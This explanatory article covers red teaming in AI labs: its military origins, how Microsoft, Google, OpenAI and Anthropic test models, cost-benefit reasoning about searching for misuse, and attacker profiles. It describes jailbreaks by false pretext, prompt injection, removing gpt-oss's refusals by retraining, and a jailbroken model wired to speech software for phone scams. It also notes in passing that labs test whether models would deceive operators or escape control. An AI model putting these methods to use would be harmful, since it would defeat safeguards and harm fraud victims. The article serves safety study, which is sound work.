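# Red teaming in AI labs: playing the malicious user to find misuse first

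## What red teaming is and how AI labs came to use it

Red teaming is when a group of people acts as an organisation's adversary so that the organisation can find and fix its weaknesses before a real adversary exploits them. Armies did it first, then computer-security departments. AI labs, the companies that develop models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, now ask their own staff and outside experts to red-team a model before its release, and often afterwards. The tester poses as a malicious user, tries to get the model to help, and records what happens.

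Suppose a lab is some weeks away from releasing a new model. A tester plays a small-time fraudster who has a list of phone numbers but no programming skills. He asks the model for a text message that would persuade a pensioner to send money, and it refuses. He tries again under an innocent pretext, and this time the model writes something a real fraudster could use. The tester doesn't send the message to anyone. He saves the whole exchange, files it under fraud, rates the risk as medium and briefly explains why he did not rate it high. This example is fictional, but *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists much the same items as the common parts of a tester's record, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) includes a scam case among the work of Microsoft's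 testers.

A red team plays the malicious user to look for ways to misuse a model, and a blue team builds and runs the defences that the red team tests. Misuse is a person's deliberate use of a model to cause harm, which excludes accidents and harm that comes from the model's own aims. A safeguard is any measure against misuse, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its answers, monitoring, or banning an account. A jailbreak is an input, such as a false pretext, that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Developers publish some of what testers find in the system card, a report released with a model that describes its abilities, tests and safeguards.

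### From war games to language models

The "red" in red teaming comes from the Cold War. In the 1950s the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US military, began to play out the conflict with the Soviet Union as a game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of these exercises, describes two competing versions. One tried to turn human behaviour into numbers for game-theory matrices, but it failed because nobody could produce numbers accurate enough to be useful. In the other, RAND's social scientists had people play the governments, and universities and the State Department adopted this model.

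The phrase "red team" came a little later. In *Red Team*, a Council on Foreign Relations transcript of the launch event for his book of the same name, Micah Zenko dates the first public use he could find to 1963. A newspaper columnist described a strange game in the Pentagon, in which a red team argued backwards from the purchase of a bomber to the reasons for it. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, called the players his devil's advocates. Zenko argues that such teams are needed because "you can't grade your own homework". He says the people who set up a computer network cannot think as deviously about it as a common street hacker can.

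The US government tried this on its own networks in June 1997, in an exercise called Eligible Receiver. Martelle (2018) reconstructs it from declassified documents in *Eligible Receiver 97*. A red team from the National Security Agency played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to make Washington change its policies towards those states. It used off-the-shelf equipment and tools anyone could find on the internet. An interagency blue team had to advise on the response. The attackers showed they could compromise civilian infrastructure networks, and got far enough into the Defense Department's systems to degrade military command and control. Their chief targeting officer said afterwards that the blue team was on the run by the third day, and that "we only played about 30% of what we could have".

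The defenders also struggled to tell ordinary crime from a directed attack, which made it hard to decide whether the police or the military should respond. A software patch would not have solved this problem. In December 1998 the Defense Department set up its first joint cyber command, a forerunner of today's US Cyber Command.

Organizations don't always act on what their red teams find. Zenko also describes a team of six or seven people at the Federal Aviation Administration, formed in 1995, that repeatedly smuggled weapons and explosives past airport screeners. The team reported its findings, but the agency did little to make the airlines improve.

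Microsoft says it established its AI Red Team in 2018, while CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) reports that Ram Shankar Siva Kumar launched it in 2019. Either way, hardly anyone else was doing this work at the time. The team at first attacked machine-learning systems much as security professionals attacked other systems, with state hackers in mind. When GPT-4 arrived, the attacks the team had developed against earlier systems stopped working. Siva Kumar says the team had to retool completely and rethink what its job was.

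OpenAI started differently, by inviting outsiders to test its systems. Ahmad and colleagues date its external red teaming, or testing by people the developer does not employ, to the launch of the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Those testers found a type of request that got past the defences against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before deploying the system. In August 2022 it began recruiting testers for GPT-4. Forty-one researchers and professionals took part, from fields including chemistry, law and education, according to *What is Red Teaming?*, a collection of cases from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers.

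After that, the practice spread quickly. In 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers at the hacking conference DEF CON tried to get the largest language models to produce harmful content (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*). That October, President Biden signed an executive order that defined AI red teaming and required developers of the most powerful models to share their results with the government. President Trump later revoked the order, but the labs kept their red teams.

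### Neighbouring kinds of test

People often use "red teaming" for any safety test, which hides some real differences.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring method, so that anyone can compare two models. It can test only for failures that somebody has already thought of. Red teamers look for the others, and Bullwinkel and colleagues state that their work is not safety benchmarking. At OpenAI, though, a tester's finding often becomes the basis for a new automated test. Labs have also taken up automated red teaming, in which a model or program writes, sends or grades the adversarial requests. Google DeepMind did this early, using one language model to write questions for another and a scoring model to pick out those that drew harmful replies. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that such methods blur the line between red teaming and benchmarking.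 When a program sends the same thousand requests to every model and reports a percentage, it is hard to say what makes the exercise red teaming, apart from the hostile tone of the requests.

Penetration testing is an authorised attempt to get past the security features of a computer system. The fraudster in the scene above used the model through its ordinary interface, without breaking into anything. The difference shrinks when a model can act, for instance by reading a user's email or placing orders. An attacker may then hide instructions in material that the model will read, which is called prompt injection, and make somebody else's assistant act against its owner. Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026), in *How Google Does It*, maintain that the vast majority of AI security problems appear only after a company has built the model into a product and let it act. Microsoft still keeps its AI red team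 separate from its conventional one, but for this reason the two work together more and more closely.

Unlike a red team, an auditor checks whether a company has kept to a standard or a promise, usually for the benefit of someone outside the company. Red-team results may be part of the evidence, but a developer with an excellent red team can still break its promises, and a long list of jailbreaks may only mean that the testers were good.

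Labs also test a model's own aims, checking whether it would deceive its operators or escape their control without any user wanting it to. A lab may run both these tests and tests for misuse, sometimes with the same team. Microsoft's AI Red Team covers loss of human control as well as chemical, biological and nuclear threats, according to *This Microsoft security team stress-tests AI for its worst-case scenarios*. Anthropic has a separate alignment team to study risks that come from the models.

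### Attackers only, or anyone who meets a failure?

Practitioners disagree about what red teaming includes. Google's AI Red Team defines it strictly. Fabian, who directs red teaming there, and Rosenblatt describe a team that simulates real adversaries, such as states, criminals, hacktivists and malicious insiders. The team begins an exercise by deciding who the attacker is, what the attacker can do and what the attacker wants. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen (2025) want the whole field to work this way and to regard itself as a branch of cybersecurity red teaming. AI teams would gain a well-tested method for imitating realistic adversaries, along with formal rules of engagement, which are written limits on what testers may do. Conventional teams would learn that AI systems often contain bugs nobody can patch, which changes how defenders should respond to them.

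Microsoft's team has a broader model of an attack, which includes users who mean no harm. One of its regular personas is what Siva Kumar calls "a teenager with a potty mouth". His colleagues also look for harm that needs no attacker. CSO Online gives the example of Air Canada, which ended up in court after a customer relied on a refund policy that its customer-service chatbot had invented. The Frontier Model Forum also defines red teaming broadly, as a structured process for finding harmful capabilities, outputs and threats to infrastructure, and does not require anyone to play an enemy. The 2023 executive order listed discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour alongside misuse. Practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) differed in a similar way. Contract testers described simulated attacks, while a risk manager described checking output in advance for harmful content.

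The strict definition is useful for studying misuse because it requires a team to specify who is attacking, with what skill and to what end. Without those details, it is hard to tell a serious finding from a merely embarrassing one. The definition's weakness is that a chatbot's attackers and ordinary users overlap. Curious people with plenty of time and no special training found many of the most important jailbreaks, and a bored teenager may type the same sentence as a fraudster. A team that imitated only professional attackers would miss some of the techniques that professionals later pick up from amateurs.

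The vagueness also affects people outside the labs. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) finds no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of the work, and repeats the concern that some of it is done more for show than for safety. Gillespie and colleagues report the same criticism, under the name "security theater". Neither paper shows that any particular lab does this. But "our red team tested this model" could describe six months of work by specialists or an afternoon of testing by non-specialists, and readers cannot judge the claim until the company says who tested what, and what kind of user they played.

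### From early versions to released products

Red teaming can take place at several stages of a model's development. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish the versions that testers may get by the safeguards already in place. A version without any shows what the model might do for a malicious user if every defence failed, though such early versions are awkward to use and may understate what the finished model can do. Once the lab has trained the model to refuse some requests, testers can try to get around those refusals, and later the filters around the model. Only the released product has all the safeguards, including the monitoring that catches abusers, but by then real abusers have access to it too. Testing earlier can find problems before release, but further training may make the findings obsolete.

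Microsoft's work on GPT-4 shows why a lab would test more than once. In late 2022, more than 20 of its specialists, including lawyers, engineers and security staff, explored the raw model without any Microsoft safeguards. Later, while Microsoft was developing Bing Chat, its first product built on GPT-4, more than 50 people tested it in weekly rounds with the safeguards on. They had the list of risks from the first round and still found new ones. Many risks depend on what a product lets people do, so finding no problems in the model would not have shown that Bing Chat was safe.

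Testing continues after release, much of it in public. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty for reports of serious abuse and safety risks, including those that involve no conventional security flaw (OpenAI, 2026). In October, the security company Gray Swan relaunched its public contest for jailbreaking models from leading AI companies, this time with a focus on agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The prize money is $300,000, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

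### The main teams in late 2026

Microsoft's AI Red Team has perhaps the broadest scope. It tests everything from single product features to frontier models, the most capable models of their day, and its members now include a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist. The team has also sought help abroad. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) presents an External Red Team Alliance of universities, researchers and regional experts. The alliance started with 18 universities on six continents, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026).

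At Google, the AI Red Team handles security attacks on AI products, while Trust and Safety staff run red teaming for abusive content. Google's Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, across text, images, audio, video and agents, according to The AI Track's *Google Publishes 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*. The Gemini team also constantly runs automated attacks on its own model, mainly to find openings for prompt injection.

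The name of Anthropic's best-known team, the Frontier Red Team, can mislead, because much of its work is research into what models can do in anybody's hands. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page describes a group that stress-tests AI systems to learn the full extent of their abilities, covering cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. Anthropic's job advertisement for the team places it in the company's policy organisation and gives its focus for 2026 as safety with self-improving, highly autonomous systems. The company's work on biological weapons in 2023 was closer to the role-play in the opening scene. Over six months, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who probed how far the model could help someone intent on causing harm.

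OpenAI red-teams its models with outside experts, internal testers and, since this year, an automated system. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) describes an internal system that sends an attack to a target model, reads the reply, drops what failed and builds on what worked, at a volume no human team could match. GPT-Red tests for prompt injection, which is only one part of red teaming. OpenAI has also let specialists from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, look for security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that acts on the user's behalf.

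## The case for finding misuse before others do

A lab that red-teams a model pays people to work out how to do harm with its own product, and ends up with a file of methods that worked. The usual justification runs as follows:

1. Other people will look for ways to misuse the model.
2. Some of them will succeed.
3. The lab can succeed sooner, because it has the model before anyone else does.
4. A repair before release costs less than a repair afterwards, and for some releases no later repair is possible.
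5. So the lab should look before it releases.

Hardly anyone disputes that people will look for ways to misuse a model. Amateurs found many of the best-known jailbreaks for fun, and contests such as Gray Swan's now pay people to find more. The lab does have a head start, because before release it can test versions without safeguards and hire specialists who can recognise a dangerous answer. But its testers are outnumbered. Dozens of outside experts tested GPT-4 before its release, and millions of people have used it since. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* cites a theoretical argument that such odds favour the attacker when a system has a great many flaws that are each hard to find, because the attacker needs only one and the defender has to find them all.

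A lab might therefore search in good faith and miss the flaw that matters, or fix one that nobody would have exploited. Whether red teaming is worthwhile depends on how likely these outcomes are.

### What a search is worth

For a single flaw, the net benefit of searching is roughly

q·p·r·L − c − h

Here q is the chance that the lab finds the flaw, p the chance that outsiders would otherwise exploit it, L the loss if they do, and r the chance that the fix holds. The search requires c in salaries and delay, and h is the expected harm from leaks of what the testers learn.

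As a hypothetical example, suppose a weakness in a model would let fraudsters steal $10 million. The lab has a 50% chance of finding it (q = 0.5), and a fix would have an 80% chance of holding (r = 0.8). The search costs $300,000, and the expected harm from leaks is $100,000. If the chance that fraudsters would otherwise exploit the weakness (p) is 0.6, the search prevents 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × $10 million, or $2.4 million, of expected loss, for a net benefit of $2 million. If p is 0.05, the search prevents only $200,000 of expected loss, for a net loss of $200,000. The search breaks even at p = 0.1.

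A very large loss can justify a search even when p is tiny. If L is $10 billion and p is one in a thousand, the same search prevents $4 million of expected loss. This is why labs spend so much on biology, where few people would try to cause harm but one success could be terrible. But the search can also cause harm. If it created a one-in-a-thousand chance that a usable method reached someone who would use it, h would be $10 million, and the lab would do better not to search. Testers work under strict limits largely to keep that chance low.

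The formula also treats q and p as unrelated, but they probably aren't, because some flaws are easy for everybody to find. Suppose half of all flaws are easy and half are hard. The lab finds 90% of the easy flaws and 10% of the hard ones, while outsiders would exploit 9% of the easy ones and 1% of the hard ones. On average, q is still 0.5 and p is still 0.05, as in the losing example above. But most of the flaws the lab finds are easy, so outsiders would have exploited 8.2% of them. The search therefore prevents $328,000 in losses per flaw instead of $200,000, which is still less than the $400,000 it costs.

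The overlap makes a first search more valuable and later ones less so. Once the lab has fixed the easy flaws, its testers will spend their time on hard ones that outsiders were unlikely to find. With these numbers, searching for a hard flaw prevents $8,000 of expected loss.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Nobody can observe p directly. Computer security has a related figure, the rate at which a second party independently finds a software flaw that somebody already knows about. Governments want this figure because their intelligence services keep some flaws secret to use them.

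Rescorla doubted in the early 2000s that hunting for flaws did much good. Someone who finds a flaw and keeps quiet does harm only if a criminal finds it too. Someone who publishes it, even together with a fix, sets off attacks on every machine whose owner hasn't installed the fix. Rescorla concluded that publishing reduces the expected cost of intrusions only if

p<sub>r</sub> × (C<sub>priv</sub> + C<sub>pub</sub>) > C<sub>pub</sub>

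where p<sub>r</sub> is the chance of rediscovery, C<sub>priv</sub> the cost of attacks while only criminals know of the flaw, and C<sub>pub</sub> the cost of attacks once everyone does. If the two costs are equal, the chance of rediscovery has to exceed one half.

He then checked whether discoveries slowed over time, as they should if researchers were using up the supply of flaws. A public database showed only weak evidence of a slowdown. On the most favourable reading, finding half of a program's flaws took about two and a half years. The data were also consistent with a supply that was not shrinking at all, in which case rediscovery would be extremely rare.

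Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list that, in his long experience, other people tended to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla (2004) replied that the question was open and needed more study. In a later dissertation on the operating system OpenBSD, Ozment found that the rate of bug discovery was falling, and also found strong anecdotal evidence that different people independently found the same bugs.

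Two larger studies appeared in 2017. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) used a private collection of more than 200 exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. All relied on zero-days, flaws for which no public fix exists. After a year, other people had found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stock of these flaws. The figure was under 1% after 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argues that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose what their spies have found. But the RAND figures leave out anyone who found the same flaw and kept quiet, as a criminal or a spy would.

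In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found that a second party had independently reported 12.7% of more than 2,600 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The first version gave higher rates for the two browsers, partly because Google's automatic testing system had filed some of the Chrome duplicates.

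Differences in who was searching and what could be counted help explain the gap between the two studies. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who look for flaws to exploit in secret seek different flaws, with different techniques, from people who plan to publish. Herr and colleagues counted reports to a few heavily searched projects, where many people use similar tools. They could also count only until a flaw became public, because people have little reason to report a known flaw. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. If flaws in language models behave similarly, a lab that waits a month to act on a finding has lost much of its advantage.

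AI tools seem to be making it more common for different people to find the same bug. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimates that maybe a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are now reported more than once. That is one developer's impression, but people who ask similar models similar questions may well get similar answers.

Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test in *HoF-Bench*. They took 95 software flaws that their company's AI had discovered and asked ten cheap models to find them again, with four tries each. The best model found 65. When the models also had a short briefing on the code, all ten found 21 of the flaws and none found another 11. The researchers told each model which files to search, a large hint that real attackers don't get, and their company's business is finding such flaws. Still,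 the results support the idea that some flaws are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone.

None of these studies counts jailbreaks. Finding a serious flaw in Chrome takes training, but finding a jailbreak may take only patience and skill with words. Many more people can therefore search, which suggests that rediscovery is more common in language models than in browsers. It is also harder to measure, because two false pretexts may exploit the same gap in a model's training or two different gaps, and there is no agreed way to tell. Rediscovery is also only part of p, since a person who finds a jailbreak may report it, post it as a joke or use it to defraud someone.

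Rescorla's main objection is much weaker for a model that runs on the lab's own servers. He assumed that a fix reveals the flaw while most users are still exposed, and he conceded that searching for flaws might be worthwhile if developers could repair them without disclosing them. The maker of a hosted model can do this by changing the model or its filters once for every user, without publishing the method. But the repair may not last, because training a model to refuse only makes a bad answer less likely, whereas a good software patch removes a flaw permanently.

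### Releases that nobody can recall

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and alter it. After release, the developer can't filter requests, ban users or withdraw downloaded copies. Testing only the released version isn't enough, because an attacker can train the model further.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025) states that a rigorous assessment of gpt-oss, an open-weight language model, should include the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI tested this by modifying the model itself. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who couldn't build such a model from scratch but could retrain this one. They produced a version that no longer refused harmful requests,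 then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

The team easily cut the model's refusal rate to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The team then compared the retrained models with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and a few points higher than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1. The extra training hardly improved performance in cybersecurity, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

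OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either field, and the company released the model. Wallace and colleagues write that the findings contributed to the decision to release it, so the search was useful even though it found no reason to withhold the model.

OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology-related datasets. As a side result, the team found that gpt-oss still did as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in the same way. They had expected gpt-oss to do worse. A developer that removes training data to make an open model safe can't assume that it has worked.

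The "worst case" is only the worst that one team achieved in 2025. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data were limited and their tools simple. Because gpt-oss will stay in circulation while training methods improve, a later attacker may be able to make it more dangerous than they did. However, the team did not retrain the competing open models, which probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it is.

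These comparisons matter because an attacker who can't use one model may use another. L should therefore include only the additional loss that the new model makes possible. On most of the biology tests, some existing open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss, so OpenAI judged the added risk small. If every developer reasons this way, though, small additions can together bring open models to a dangerous level without any single release looking reckless. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn of this, and advise developers to consider the total risk as well as the increase.

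### Anthropic's reasons for acting early

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) argues for testing before a danger has fully developed. Biosecurity experts working with the company first decided what information was dangerous and how someone would have to combine it. Causing harm often takes many accurate pieces of information, so a single alarming answer is weak evidence of danger. The model gave sophisticated, expert-level answers only occasionally in most areas, but often in some. Anthropic judged that the model probably helped bad actors only a little, but that this help was growing fast and might become a real danger within two or three years.

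The same work also led to fixes. Changes in training reduced the harmful answers, and filters made it harder to collect all the pieces of information an attacker would need. Anthropic concluded that the time to act was at the first faint signs of risk.

The 2023 forecast looks reasonable in hindsight. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology. This was OpenAI's own classification, and it doesn't show that anyone had used the model to make a weapon. Outsiders also can't check the 2023 findings, because Anthropic kept the details secret to avoid helping attackers.

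In April 2026 Anthropic applied similar reasoning to flaws in other people's software. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find such flaws and combine them into complete attacks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a primary reason for not releasing the model generally. Instead, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company gave selected organisations that build or maintain critical software a "head start" with the model and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* describes the aim as securing important software "before comparable AI tools reach wider audiences". Anthropic was also using the preview to develop safeguards for a broader release, according to its *Defend at the pace threats now demand*.

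Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June, the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and the company was adding about 150 organisations. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it, and nobody knows how many of these flaws an attacker would have found.

Some observers suspected that the launch of Claude Mythos Preview was a sales technique. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares it with OpenAI's conduct in 2019, when the company promoted its text generator GPT-2 while withholding it as dangerous. Society later adjusted to much stronger models. Rescorla had made a related point that people who hunt for software flaws can profit from publicity even when the public loses.

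Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview gained attention, but outsiders have tested it. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model improved significantly on simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks and puts Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, mostly in exploiting flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Mythos Preview's lead in finding flaws was less clear, because spending on the search had also risen sharply. In curl, one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

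If other models could find the same flaws, withholding Mythos Preview would achieve little. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three other models on six flaws linked to Mythos, pointing them to the files that contained the flaws. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. The models in HoF-Bench did much better, but on different flaws, more than half of them in web applications. Six flaws are too few to settle whether other models can find what Mythos finds, and the amount of searching may matter as much as the model. The case for early access therefore rests more firmly on Mythos Preview's skill at building attacks than at finding flaws.

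A critic can accept all this and still ask why Anthropic built the model. The formula compares searching with not searching once the model exists, so it can't justify creating the risk. The usual reply, that somebody else would have built it anyway, is hard to reconcile with the case for early access. Defenders gain only a short head start if rivals are close behind. But if rivals are far behind, Anthropic brought the danger forward and is partly why defenders need the head start.

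Early access also increases the risk of leaks, since each partner is another place the model can leak from. SingerLewak's *Anthropic's Mythos Preview* (2026), a consultancy's summary, mentions reported unauthorised access through an outside vendor. By late April Anthropic had not named the vendor or explained how the failure occurred.

### The duty to test under the EU AI Act

Most of the loss from misuse falls on people outside the lab, such as a pensioner who loses her savings, but the lab pays to search for misuse and delays its product to do so. A lab that counted only its own money would search too little, even where the benefit to society was large. This is a good reason to make the search a legal duty, and the European Union has created such a duty.

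Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing to identify and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale harm to public health or safety. The Act presumes that a model falls under this rule if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The exemptions for open-source models don't cover this duty. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

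Under the Act, a provider can't skip the search for misuse because it considers misuse unlikely, but it has a good deal of freedom over how hard to look and which malicious users its testers should imitate. The Act doesn't set a number of hours or testers, and the testers can be the provider's own staff or independent outsiders.

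## Choosing which malicious user to play

What testers find depends largely on which malicious user they imitate. A half-correct answer about chemistry may be useless to a novice but save a chemist a week of work. A model that refuses a blunt request for a scam message may help someone who asks patiently over several days.

Labs choose which malicious user to play by threat modelling. A threat model is a written account of who might cause which harm to whom, how, and with what resources. It should include an attacker profile, which describes the malicious user's goal, skill, resources, access and patience so a tester can play the part.

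### Working back from the harm

Ahmad and colleagues say that each area OpenAI's testers cover should ideally come with the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" Suppose a widow loses her savings to a man she has met only online. The risk is fraud, it falls on a lonely person with money, and the man poses it.

The romance scammer wants money and has nothing against the widow personally, so he will drop her for an easier victim if she becomes suspicious. He has to find her, write to her convincingly for weeks, remember what he has told her, invent a reason for needing money, and collect it without getting caught. A chatbot could help a great deal with the writing, remembering and inventing, but much less with the collecting, so the testers should spend their time on the long correspondence. The widow's nephew, who knows her and her bank, needs no romance and might only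 want help forging a letter.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also advise starting with the harm, because in their experience at Microsoft this is more likely to turn up something that matters in the real world than starting with a favourite attack. They then ask what the system can do and where people will use it. For example, some attacks hide a request in encoded text. A small model that can't decode the text can't act on the request, so testing it that way would probably waste time. The setting can matter more than the model's abilities. The same model is much riskier when summarising patients' records than when helping people write stories.

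At OpenAI, staff usually choose the first areas to test because they have seen the early results and expect the model to have improved in certain areas. Outside experts then narrow or widen the list. For GPT-4, the priorities included the natural sciences and cybersecurity, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 they included misleading pictures and bias. In the sciences, OpenAI asks whether the model changes how quickly or accurately someone can do a task, how much it costs, or how much expertise it requires. Testers need a particular attacker in mind to answer that, since a company may now be able to afford a task that a student still can't.

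A red team can work back only from a harm that somebody has already thought of, so OpenAI also lets some testers explore without a threat model.

### Microsoft's model of an attack

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe every attack under five headings:

- **System:** the model or application under test, including the software around it.
- **Actor:** the person the tester imitates, who may be a criminal or an ordinary user.
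- **Tactics, techniques and procedures:** tactics are the stages of the attack, such as gaining access. Techniques are the methods used at each stage, and procedures are the steps needed to reproduce the attack.
- **Weakness:** the flaw that makes the attack possible.
- **Impact:** the harm that follows.

Where it can, the team labels tactics and techniques with entries from two public catalogues, MITRE ATT&CK for conventional computer attacks and MITRE ATLAS for attacks on AI. A single attack may combine several techniques, exploit several weaknesses and have several impacts.

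One of their published cases concerns a phone scam, in which the actor was a scammer and the system was a state-of-the-art language model. The tactics were to access the model through its ordinary programming interface, then evade its defences with a jailbreak. The testers also linked the model to ready-made speech software so that it could listen to a victim and answer in a natural voice. The weakness was insufficient safety training, and the potential impact was that a victim would lose money or have their identity stolen.

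Imagining the scammer led the testers to look beyond the model itself. If they had only typed requests, they would have learned that the model could write a scammer's lines. But a scammer would rather have a system that makes the calls for him, and the team showed that he could build one from existing tools. This was a proof of concept, so it doesn't show how many people would fall for such a call. The published profile also doesn't specify the scammer's skill, budget or patience. Connecting the tools takes some technical ability, so it is unclear how many real scammers could do it.

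### Why simple attacks come first

By October 2024, Microsoft's team had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude from this work that testers should try simple attacks before sophisticated ones.

Some sophisticated attacks use gradients, which are calculations of how small changes to an input would alter a model's output. An attacker can use them to search for an input that produces the answer he wants. But the search takes a lot of computation and usually requires full access to the model, which most commercial services don't give. In Microsoft's tests, basic methods often worked just as well, and sometimes better. Jailbreaks that people write by hand also spread much more widely on internet forums than computed ones do.

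Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of web pages that had evaded an AI system for detecting phishing, the theft of passwords through fake sites. In 100 suspicious examples, the criminals used tricks such as cropping or stretching a company's logo.

Attackers use simple methods largely because they cost less. Since no system is unbreakable, defenders try to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it. When Microsoft's team wrote, jailbreaking most models was still cheap, so criminals had little reason to use more expensive methods. A lab that has blocked the cheap attacks should expect attackers with enough at stake to try expensive ones, and should change its attacker profiles accordingly. Simple attacks may also be overrepresented in the evidence because clever ones are harder to notice.

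### What skill, money, time and access change

A tester who plays a novice can't use her own expertise. She can't fill in a step the model leaves out or correct a mistake her character wouldn't have noticed. Such a test mostly shows whether the model can explain things clearly and help the user recover from errors. An expert doesn't need that help, so a tester who plays one checks whether the model saves months of work or supplies knowledge from a field the expert never studied.

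A rich attacker can buy accounts, computing power and other people's skill. This is why OpenAI's staff, when they played one, retrained gpt-oss instead of only prompting it.

Patience matters because models don't answer the same way every time. Suppose each attempt at a request has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. Someone who gives up after five attempts succeeds about 5% of the time, since 1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.05, while someone who makes 500 attempts succeeds more than 99% of the time. A tester who stops after five attempts would therefore probably miss the weakness. In practice the patient attacker may lose his account long before the 500th attempt, so the test should include the monitoring that would catch him. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly calls for threat models that take the company's safeguards into account.

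Access ranges from an ordinary account to a stolen copy of the model or a job at the lab. These resources can also substitute for one another. A rich amateur can hire an expert, and a poor one can copy a jailbreak that an expert has posted. A red teamer playing a low-skill user should therefore rule out only the clever attacks that nobody has made easy to copy.

### The attackers in safety frameworks

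The largest labs publish frameworks stating which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger protection. Many of these thresholds specify a type of attacker.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapon, where the attackers are individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. For novel weapons, Anthropic worries about a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. A model would cross that threshold if it could replace, for such a team, a specialist of whom there are perhaps hundreds in the world. Where a model could automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic adds its own employees, including the chief executive, and users backed by top-tier states.

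OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses similar tiers. In the middle tier for biological and chemical threats, the model can help a novice with a basic relevant background create a known threat. In the top tier, it can help an expert develop a new one, or complete the engineering without human intervention. In the middle tier for cyberattacks, the model can help small organisations carry out attacks on a larger scale. In the top tier, it can find and exploit flaws by itself, with hardly any need for a human attacker.

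Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers to "low to medium resourced actors" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Its threshold for cyberattacks doesn't specify an attacker. Google also distinguishes people who misuse a model from people who steal it. The groups that would gain most from help with a biological weapon are unlikely to be able to carry out the most difficult thefts, while a well-resourced state might want to steal a model that is good at cyberattacks. A lab that used the same profile for the misuser and the thief would get at least one of them wrong.

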